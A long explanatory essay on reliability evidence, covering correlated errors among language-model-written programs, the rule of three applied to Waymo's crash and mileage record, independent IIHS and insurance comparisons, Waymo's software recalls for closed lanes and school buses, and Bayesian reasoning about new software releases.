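Cost used to limit multi-version programming, since five versions cost about five times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun experimenting with many implementations of one specification. But lower cost doesn't reduce the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. If programs from most of the models fail on the same inputs, a hundred programs may be little better than three.

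Language models may also share mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. These were not programming tasks, and models may behave differently when they can run their code and see what breaks. Still, models that learned from much the same text could easily share a misconception, as the students did about cosines.

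Knight and Leveson's method would measure this directly for code. Researchers could have different models write programs from one specification, run them all on a million inputs and count the inputs on which more than one fails. The result would matter for checking as well as for voting, because a developer who has one model write a program and a second model test it relies on the second to think of cases the first forgot, such as three points in a line that form an angle of 180 degrees.

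## Waymo's crash record and how many miles are enough

In 2009, LessWrong readers discussed whether driverless cars could yet be called safer than human drivers. One reader guessed that it would take about ten million trips to find out. Another found that American drivers had 37,248 fatal crashes in 3.03 trillion miles in 2007, or one for every 81.35 million miles, and calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 243.7 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they were at least as safe. Nobody had a fleet that could drive that far at the time. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, which is enough to try the calculation and ask whether the result should sway someone who distrusts Waymo.

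### The rule of three

Suppose that a fleet has fatal crashes at a steady rate of *r* per mile, each independent of the others. The chance that it has none in *n* miles is then:

P(no fatal crash) = e^(−*rn*)

This falls to 5% when *rn* reaches 2.996. Statisticians round that to 3 and call the result the *rule of three*: if something has not happened in *n* miles, then with 95% confidence its rate is no higher than 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above one fatal crash in 81.35 million miles therefore takes about three times that many miles without a fatal crash, which is the commenter's figure.

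The 95% means that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-twenty chance of getting that far with a clean record. It does not mean that the fleet is 95% likely to be safer, because that probability also depends on what a person believed beforehand. If the only alternative is a fleet that matches human drivers, the clean record multiplies the odds that the fleet is safer by at most 20. The sceptic in the earlier illustration, who started at 20%, would end at about 83% at most. The commenter was willing to accept far fewer miles because they thought from the start that the cars would probably be safer. Someone who distrusts engineers doesn't start with that belief and would need more miles.

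Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a similar estimate in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, instead of the rate of fatal crashes, and arrived at 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A clean record over those miles would show only that the cars' death rate was below the human one. Estimating their rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if it matched the human rate, because the estimate becomes that precise only after about a hundred deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on the market.

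Some machines must be so reliable that no practical amount of testing can show they are safe enough. Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that may fail no more than once in a billion hours. To show that it meets this standard, by the rule of three, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years on a single machine. Littlewood and Strigini expressed the limits of testing in another way. If all we know is that a program has run for a certain time without failing, it has roughly an even chance of running that long again without failing.

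Matching human drivers is much easier than meeting the aircraft software standard of one failure per billion hours. People drive an average of 81.35 million miles per fatal crash, which takes about 2.7 million hours at 30 miles an hour. They therefore have fatal crashes about 370 times as often as the aircraft software is allowed to fail. A thousand cars driving nonstop could cover 2.7 million hours in less than four months.

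The rule also assumes that crashes happen independently and at a steady rate. A clean record of 250 million miles is therefore weak evidence against a common-cause failure, which one reader in the 2009 discussion feared could kill many people at once. The rate may not stay steady either, because each software release changes the risk, as Jang (2026) warns insurers in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

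### The fatal crashes

*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, by a Texas injury lawyer (Reyes, 2026), lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars through August 2026. The first was a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco on January 19, 2025. Another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, according to NBC Bay Area.

The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, at 1:21 a.m. on September 14, 2025. Waymo described it in the *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which it had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. An empty Waymo had slowed to 8 miles an hour to turn right into a parking lot and was yielding to a pedestrian. A motorcycle hit the Waymo's left rear corner from behind, and the rider fell into the road, where a passing car hit him and drove off. Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run*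 (2025) confirms the order of events. The rider was 18, and the driver who left was a 19-year-old who had been in a bar and later turned herself in. But the police statement says only that the motorcyclist collided with a turning self-driving car, so the description of the Waymo slowing and yielding is the company's.

The third was in Dallas on August 7, 2026. According to the preliminary police account, an SUV hit a man who was crossing outside a crosswalk and threw him into the opposite lane, where he struck an empty Waymo. Waymo reported that its car had detected him, slowed down and touched him at about 5 miles an hour.

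None of this suggests that a Waymo ran anyone over, and Reyes notes that the records do not establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths. But it would be unfair to leave the crashes out for that reason, because the human crash rate also includes crashes involving blameless drivers. The Dallas crash is excluded because it happened after June and in a city outside the five areas in Waymo's mileage total. That leaves two fatal crashes in 271 million miles.

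At the commenter's rate of one fatal crash per 81.35 million miles, human drivers would have had about 3.3 over the same distance. Waymo would have barely passed the test with no fatal crashes and failed it with one. With two, the record is almost no evidence that Waymo is safer, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer more than a third of the time.

The commenter's benchmark makes human drivers look too good, though, because it counts crashes rather than the vehicles in them. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. The benchmark counts one crash in 200 miles, even though each driver had a crash in 100 miles. A company's record covers only its own cars, so it should be compared with the rate for each driver. The national figure also includes freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

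Data published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, allow a better comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, a study of crashes between 2021 and 2024, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion non-freeway miles in the urban areas where Waymo then operated. At that rate, one per 45 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

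| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Chance of so few at one per 81.35 million miles | Chance of so few at one per 45 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| One or none | 15% | 1.8% |
| Two or fewer | 35% | 6.3% |

On the better benchmark, two fatal crashes narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. Waymo would have reached it at about 286 million miles with no more fatal crashes, or at about 352 million with a third. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so one more fatal crash, even one in which a motorcyclist hits the back of a Waymo, can postpone the result by about four months.

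Waymo accepts that it has not driven enough miles to compare death rates, and it does not publish a separate death rate. It instead cites a simulation of reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This will not persuade a sceptic, because Waymo designed both the software and the simulation.

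### Injuries are easier to count

Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where it operates. By the rule of three, a fleet with no injury crashes could be shown to be safer than human drivers in less than a million miles. Waymo's cars have had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Over 271 million miles, this comes to about 182, while human drivers would have had about 1,023. Waymo advertises this difference as 841, or 82%, fewer injury crashes.

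Waymo's 271 million miles are enough to show that its crash rate is lower than the human rate, though some people object that Americans drive trillions of miles each year. The human rate is already known very precisely, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's side. Waymo had 182 crashes, and at the human rate there would have been more than a thousand. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

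Crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody are a closer guide to deaths. Waymo's cars had about three, compared with about 58 predicted by its benchmark. This doesn't quite settle how often the cars kill people, since they could in principle have few crashes of most kinds but unusually many deadly ones. Still, a fleet that avoids 95% of serious crashes is unlikely to kill people as often as human drivers do.

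Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 its benchmark predicts. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 reported and 169 predicted. One would expect this difference for a careful car among ordinary drivers, because it can avoid running red lights but can't stop the driver behind it from looking at a phone.

Two journalists checked this by reading the crash reports for Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). One of them went through 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, something ran into a moving one. Fault was hard to assign in only four, including one near a school in Santa Monica, where a Waymo hit a child after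 braking from 17 miles an hour to 6. Waymo said a human could not have stopped as quickly, but the journalists thought the car perhaps should have been going slower to begin with, since children were arriving for school.

### Who did the counting

These statistics come from Waymo, and so do the best-known papers on the subject. Waymo's researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, compared its cars with human drivers after 7.1 million miles and again after 56.7 million. In the earlier paper, they reported 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Both papers passed peer review. Waymo also releases the mileage in each area and an identifying number for every crash, so anyone can look up the federal report and repeat the arithmetic. Peer reviewers can spot an unfair comparison, but they can't detect a crash that the company left out.

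The reinsurance company Swiss Re used insurance claims to compare Waymo with human drivers, first over 3.8 million miles and then over 25.3 million. In the longer study, Jang reports, other people made nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for injuries. That was 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, which implies that people driving the same distance would have faced about 75 and 25. Compared with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

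Insurance claims appeal to a sceptic as evidence because the person whose car a Waymo damaged files the claim and stands to gain money from it. People also tend to claim against the party at fault, so claims leave out many crashes that the Waymo did not cause. But the study was not independent of Waymo, which employed some of its authors and supplied the mileage. Swiss Re would lose money if it underestimated the risk of cars it insured, which gives it a reason to be accurate, but a determined sceptic need not find that reason decisive.

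The IIHS study has no Waymo authors. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal crash reports from several companies, describing 977 separate incidents. They removed those that happened off public roads or with a human driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. That left 736. Companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report a scraped bumper, so the three researchers read every description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and company branding. At least two had to agree. They kept both clear and doubtful cases, which left 64 crashes involving Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel.

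| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

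Allowing for chance, the overall reduction could be anywhere between 60% and 75%. The Austin result means very little, since it depends on two crashes. The total doesn't depend much on the mix of cities either, since weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives a reduction of 67%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis. Crashes with cyclists were not clearly less frequent, but there were only three.

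The researchers also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo about 40% less often, though this could be chance. There is no sign that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind more often than they hit one another, as one would expect if the cars often braked for no reason. Many people suspect that cautious robots cause rear-end crashes this way.

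The weak point is the reasonable-person test, which the researchers used to select 64 of Waymo's 372 crashes. Counting all 372 would give Waymo a rate of 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of 4.06, but it would unfairly compare every Waymo crash, however minor, with only those human crashes that reached the police. The two rates would be equal if about 203 of the 372 counted. Across all companies, 16% of the rejected crashes had police involvement noted in their reports. Adding that share of Waymo's rejected crashes brings its total to about 113, or 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

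In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". This seems fair, because the study supports a claim only about Waymo's cars on city streets in places where Waymo had chosen to operate.

### Which human drivers?

Waymo and the IIHS disagree most about San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and the IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds. Part of the difference is that Waymo's figure covers only crashes with injuries, and the IIHS found injuries to be 76% less frequent there. Most of the remaining difference comes from the figures used for human drivers.

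Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS's is 1.27. Waymo increases the police figures because people don't report about a third of injury crashes, but without that correction its benchmark would still be about 4.6. Geography probably explains much of the remaining difference. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be in dense, crash-prone parts of the city. The IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo offered no rides.

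Waymo's method is better in principle, since a taxi in central San Francisco meets more hazards per mile than a commuter in a suburb. But it also gives the company more choices, and a suspicious reader may question each of them. One way to avoid the argument is to compare Waymo's own injury rate, which includes even minor alleged injuries, with the lower human rate from the IIHS. This comparison is less favorable to Waymo than either analysis, because the IIHS figure doesn't adjust for unreported crashes.

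| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's human benchmark | Reduction | Human rate from the IIHS | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1.33 | 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 1.27 | 47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 1.73 | 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 1.42 | 63% |

Waymo's figures run to June 2026 and the human ones stop in 2024, so the percentages are only rough. But Waymo's crash rate is lower than the human rate in every city, usually by half or more. The dispute over the benchmark is almost entirely about how much safer the cars are.

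Another complaint is that the average human driver is a poor standard. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading messages. A sober, attentive person deciding whether to drive home or call a Waymo wants to know how the car compares with sober, attentive drivers. Teoh and colleagues similarly argue that having fewer crashes than people does not make a car safe, because people could drive much better than they do. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. It also says that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

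That reply is reasonable for a regulator, who has to consider traffic as a whole, but less so for the careful driver. Waymo's rate is 82% below the average, so a careful driver would need to crash about 18% as often as the average driver to match it. Some people probably do, but many more believe they do and have no driving record long enough to check. At the average rate, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would have an injury crash about once in 22 years.

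### Slow streets and empty cars

Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven few miles on them. The IIHS left them out because Waymo's cars did not use them without a human driver during the study period. So neither analysis provides evidence about safety on freeways, where speeds are higher and a car in trouble may have nowhere to stop.

In October 2025, a Waymo that was not supposed to use freeways took a wrong turn onto US 101, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and stopped in the right-hand lane. For more than two minutes, other drivers drove around it. Then an SUV pulled out to pass and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, according to Understanding AI.

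Nothing had touched the Waymo, so the crash would not appear in Waymo's comparison even if it had happened on a city street. The company counts only crashes in which something hits its car, because police databases also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. The rule is consistent, but it excludes the harm that a badly placed car can do to other people without being hit. Such crashes seem to be uncommon. They made up only two of the 78 crashes the journalists read about, so including them would barely change the rate.

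Even off the freeway, Waymo's driving may be unusually slow. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None happened on roads with a limit above 45, compared with a fifth of the human crashes. Low speeds make injuries less likely and less severe, so some of Waymo's safety record may be due to the streets rather than the software. But slow streets in busy districts also have more junctions, parked cars and pedestrians, which should make crashes more frequent. Nobody has published the miles that Waymo and human drivers cover at each speed limit, so the two effects can't be separated. Waymo's weighting by location partly corrects for this, which is another reason to prefer it to a regional average.

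About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, which suggests that its cars do more of their driving at night, when crashes are more common. The benchmarks don't correct for this, so the comparison probably makes Waymo look worse than it should. Neither the Waymo data nor the human data covers much driving in snow, because hardly any falls in these cities, so a passenger in Boston or Denver can learn little from the record about a winter journey.

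Unlike a human-driven car, a Waymo on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside who could be hurt. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed, the Waymo was empty. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people in the Waymo.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses crash reports from all the driverless car companies to measure how empty cars affect the injury rate. Among comparable crashes, 66% of those with human drivers injured somebody, compared with 28% of those with driverless cars. The latter share rose to 44% when Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

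That matters for how much credit the driving deserves, but it doesn't come close to explaining Waymo's results. If every Waymo had carried passengers and its injury rate had risen in the proportion Jang found, by a little over half, the rate would be about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below Waymo's benchmark. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent, and a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, who can be hurt whether or not the car is carrying passengers.

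### What Waymo would have to hide

All the analyses rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven, and all except the insurance studies also rely on it for crash data. Even independent researchers, such as those at IIHS, are analysing the company's own records. Federal rules require Waymo to report crashes, but they don't guarantee complete reports, since its former rival Cruise gave regulators an incomplete account of a crash.

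The earlier illustration showed that a report from a distrusted maker can't be more convincing than the maker is honest, but that maker only had to announce one false result. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, then by the company's own benchmark it must have concealed 841 crashes in which somebody said they were hurt. Most of those people would have had a reason to call the police, see a doctor or find a lawyer, and journalists in San Francisco cover robotaxi accidents that wouldn't make the news if a human had been driving.

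Exaggerating the miles would require help from fewer people outside the company than hiding crashes. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, it would have to have driven 48 million miles and claimed 271 million to produce the same result. That is also hard to believe, because anyone can count the cars on the street, though no outside body appears to audit the total mileage. The IIHS's human crash rates are less favorable to Waymo, so a smaller lie would be enough. In San Francisco, for example, cars no safer than human drivers could produce Waymo's reported injury crash rate if the company hid about half of those crashes or doubled its miles.

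Smaller dishonesties are easier to imagine, because Waymo writes the descriptions of its own crashes and readers rely on them to judge severity and blame. Jang tested how much the wording matters by having a language model read crash descriptions from several companies and decide which vehicle had struck the other. Records of where the vehicles touched showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The model identified only seven of them, even though Jang had told it to go by the points of contact. A description can have this effect without being false. For example, a company can write that its car "made contact" with a bicycle and leave a reader unsure which of them was moving.

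This is a reason to give more weight to facts that a company can't easily obscure with wording, such as whether an airbag inflated. For the most serious crashes, Waymo takes injury severity from police reports, so someone outside the company has judged it. A sceptic can trust those figures more than any account of who was to blame, including those of the Tempe and Dallas deaths.

Waymo is the only company that publishes enough data to calculate a crash rate. The others have to report their crashes, but not how far they drive. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 crashes of Cruise's cars with nobody at the wheel that a person might have reported to the police, but could not say whether that was better or worse than human drivers because they did not know how many miles the cars had driven. Tesla removes nearly all the important information from its federal reports, including the description of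 what happened, according to Understanding AI. The IIHS researchers want the government to require every company to report its mileage by month and place. Until it does, a passenger who distrusts all these companies equally can check Waymo's record, but has little besides the other companies' word to judge them by.

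## Waymo's recalls: one fault in every car

An average crash rate doesn't show whether a fleet's cars fail one at a time or all together, and it leaves out failures that don't cause a crash. Waymo had a failure of this kind in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars began stopping at the dark signals, some in the middle of junctions, and traffic backed up behind them. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

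In a blog post a few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for a response. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. It said it would in future send the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less delay.

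An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each need a minute of help once an hour. That makes about 17 requests a minute, which 30 staff can easily handle. Then the lights go out, and every moving car needs help once every four minutes. The queue grows until only 120 cars are moving, because 120 cars generate the 30 requests a minute that the staff can clear. The other 880 are stopped in the street, each waiting about half an hour for help. Doubling the staff would still leave 760 cars stopped.

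### Closed lanes in spring and autumn

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. Its published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it gave little indication of how the cars would perform there. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that Waymo filled in and the agency published, describes what went wrong. In six incidents in Phoenix, on April 11 and 19, 2026, cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, and on June 8 its safety board decided on a recall.

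Recalling a driverless car usually means sending it new software. When Waymo first filed the report with NHTSA on June 17, it only outlined the remedy and promised to update the filing. According to the amended version of July 2, the new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo started installing it on June 16, began returning cars to freeways on June 25, and had updated every car by June 29.

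According to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to keep cars away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

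| Dates in 2026 | Closed-lane incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6 in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving and improved its handling of planned closures |
| May 18 | 7 cars in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving, then updated the software in June |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Updated the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | 3 cars | Suspended freeway rides after California's ban and issued a recall |

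California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. A department spokesperson called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions, but it also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists those markets as Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

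On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix. The other concerned junctions where a police officer directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, something then blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished installing the fix for police-directed junctions on November 6, before the public heard of the recall.

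Press reports differ on how many cars these recalls covered. Rivers gives 4,488 for each of the November recalls, which seems to be the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that put the number at 3,871, but that is the figure in the June filing. The difference between the two figures doesn't reliably measure the fleet's growth, because the June recall covered only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver, while the November recalls also included the sixth generation. The June form's estimate that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect is more telling than either count. Waymo's cars all had the fault because they ran the same software, whereas a carmaker that recalls a batch of brake hoses may expect to find only a few bad ones.

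### At 3:27 on a Wednesday

The readers who calculated in 2009 how many miles driverless cars would need also argued about this. One feared a strange software failure that would kill many people at once, and another answered that people have strange failures too. The first reader agreed, but said that people don't all fail at 3:27 on a Wednesday afternoon across the whole country.

If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars broke down on one day in 10,000, independently of the others, the fleet would have about one breakdown every two days. If all the cars instead shared a single fault that appeared on one day in 10,000, all 4,488 would break down together, on average once every 27 years.

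| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average breakdowns per day | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average wait for a breakdown | 2.2 days | 27 years |
| Cars that break down at once | Usually one | 4,488 |
| Chance of a clean record over five years | Practically zero | 83% |

If faults were independent, ten or more cars would break down on the same day about once in 45 million years, and a tow-truck company could serve the fleet with a handful of trucks. No city could rely on so few if every car had the same fault, because many could stall at once. An ambulance that can drive around one stalled car may be unable to get through a street full of them.

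For a single passenger, though, the two fleets are equally risky, because in both, the passenger's car fails on one day in 10,000. Someone deciding whether to ride home tonight can reasonably go by the average, but a regulator or fire chief can't. This helps explain how Waymo could cite its injury statistics and California could ban it from freeways without either being wrong about the facts.

A shared fault also makes a good record much less informative. By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 days without a failure, or 82 years, to rule out a fault that strikes the whole fleet on one day in 10,000. Adding cars doesn't shorten the wait, because the fault strikes every car on the same day. A fleet with this fault has an 83% chance of going five years without a failure, while the fleet with independent faults would have about 820 breakdowns in that time.

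Waymo's closed-lane fault was somewhere between these extremes. Every car had it, but it affected only cars that met certain kinds of closure, so the incidents came in clusters of five or seven. More driving helps find a fault like that, since a larger fleet meets more closures. It would have helped less with the power cut, because thousands of ordinary days at working traffic lights don't test how the cars behave when a third of a city's signals fail. Reliability engineers sometimes use a *beta factor*, the fraction of a part's failures that it shares with neighbouring parts. Nobody has published one for a driverless fleet, and it would be hard to estimate from so few large failures.

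Human drivers are not fully independent either. Ice, fog and New Year's Eve affect many of them at once, and the same dark traffic signals confused people in San Francisco. But some drivers cope better than others, and they don't all have to wait for an answer from the same office. Separately written programs also failed on the same inputs in the 27-program experiment, but a fleet running one program has no variety.

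An advantage of shared software is that a repair can reach every car as quickly as a fault can. In November 2025, Waymo corrected a fault in 3,067 cars within twelve days. No driving school could retrain that many people so fast, and many owners of ordinary cars never bring them in for recall repairs.

### What an old record says about new software

The fault caused some Waymos to set off too soon after stopping for a school bus, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and pulls in the arm. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses, and it caused no such trouble until a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the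 new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

Waymo put the release into wide use in mid-September. Its monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Police or other authorities issued 12 citations over the next two months, but nobody was hit. The millions of miles Waymo had driven before August could not have revealed the fault, because it did not yet exist.

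Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by a long series of software releases, most of which no longer run in any car. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about seven weeks, or roughly 27 million miles at Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 102 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, about 18, so it would soon be clear if a release was no safer than human drivers at avoiding injuries. But human drivers would be in only about 0.6 fatal crashes over the same distance, so Waymo will usually replace a release long before anyone could measure its fatal crash rate.

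So an assessor has to carry some evidence over from the old software, and deciding how much is difficult. Bayes' rule needs a starting belief, in principle a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one in that detail. Littlewood, Strigini and others have developed *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires only the few beliefs that the assessor can defend and uses the assumptions least favourable to the system for everything else.

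Suppose that long experience has shown the old software to have one fatal crash in 50 million miles, a rate written *r*. The assessor has confidence *c* that the new software is no worse. The new software then drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, and the assessor wants to know whether its rate is below some limit *b*, such as one in 10 million. In the least favourable case, new software that is no worse is also no better, and new software that is worse has a rate just above the limit, where a clean record is least likely to expose it. This gives:

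confidence that the rate is within *b* = *c* ÷ [*c* + (1 − *c*) × e^(−(*b* − *r*)*n*)]

Thirty million clean miles raise an assessor's confidence from 90% to 99%, or from 50% to about 92%. These gains are worthwhile, but they apply only to the claim that the new software is no more than five times as dangerous as the old. If the assessor sets *b* equal to *r*, to ask whether the new software is no worse at all, the exponential equals 1. In the worst case, their confidence then stays at its starting value, *c*, however long the clean record.

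The calculation assumes that crashes happen independently, at a steady rate, and on roads like those the cars will use later. It also depends on *c*, which is mostly a judgement about the people who wrote the update and the tests they ran on it. One could instead base *c* on how many earlier updates made the cars worse. That would require crash and mileage data for each release, but Waymo publishes its mileage by area.

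*On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) proves that an assessor who is certain that new software is an improvement can still be too optimistic if they begin with the same beliefs about it as about the old software. Those beliefs seem cautious because the new software can only be better.

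To see why, suppose the old software is equally likely to have no fatal fault or to have one that causes a crash every million miles. If it then drives 10 million miles safely, the chance that it has the fault falls below one in 20,000, because the fault would almost certainly have caused a crash by then. Now suppose an update makes the fault, if there is one, cause crashes a tenth as often. The new software is at least as safe in every case, but the fault is harder to rule out. After 10 million safe miles, there is still a 27% chance that the software has it, because a fault that causes a crash every 10 million miles could easily cause none in that distance.

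### Depending on the people who fix it

It is unclear whether the closed-lane recalls of June and November concerned the same bug. In June, Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. Those are separate problems, and fixing one might not fix the other. The November recall also covered a newer generation of the system. But the distinction makes little difference to a road worker behind the cones. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, California's regulator stresses that the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

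The school-bus fix may not have worked either. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether it had failed, after more reports of Waymos passing stopped buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Together with the November 6 update, which failed in three cars within three days, this reflects poorly on the repair team.

The verification argument is also strongest here. A new repair has no operating record, so at first people have little reason to trust it more than they trust the engineers who diagnosed the fault and tested the fix. Outsiders see very little of that work. When an ordinary car goes in for a recall, a dealer's mechanic handles the part and the owner can tell whether a noise has stopped. Waymo owns all its cars and updates them itself, so its recall forms list no dealers or owners to notify.

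Outsiders do see the failures, though. Bus cameras record them, and police officers and passers-by with phones have no reason to protect Waymo. Waymo's repairs also have a track record, which is now long enough to say that its fixes for closed lanes deserve less confidence than its ability to avoid collisions at a junction.

Some remedies require very little confidence in anyone's diagnosis. Taking the cars off freeways keeps them out of closed freeway lanes whatever the cause of the fault, and commuters can check that Waymo has done it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerned cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, and Waymo's interim remedy was also to limit where they could go. These restrictions reduce what the cars can do. To return to freeways, Waymo has to show California that a more ambitious fix works, and the state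 has given no timetable for deciding.

### Whether people are too hard on machines

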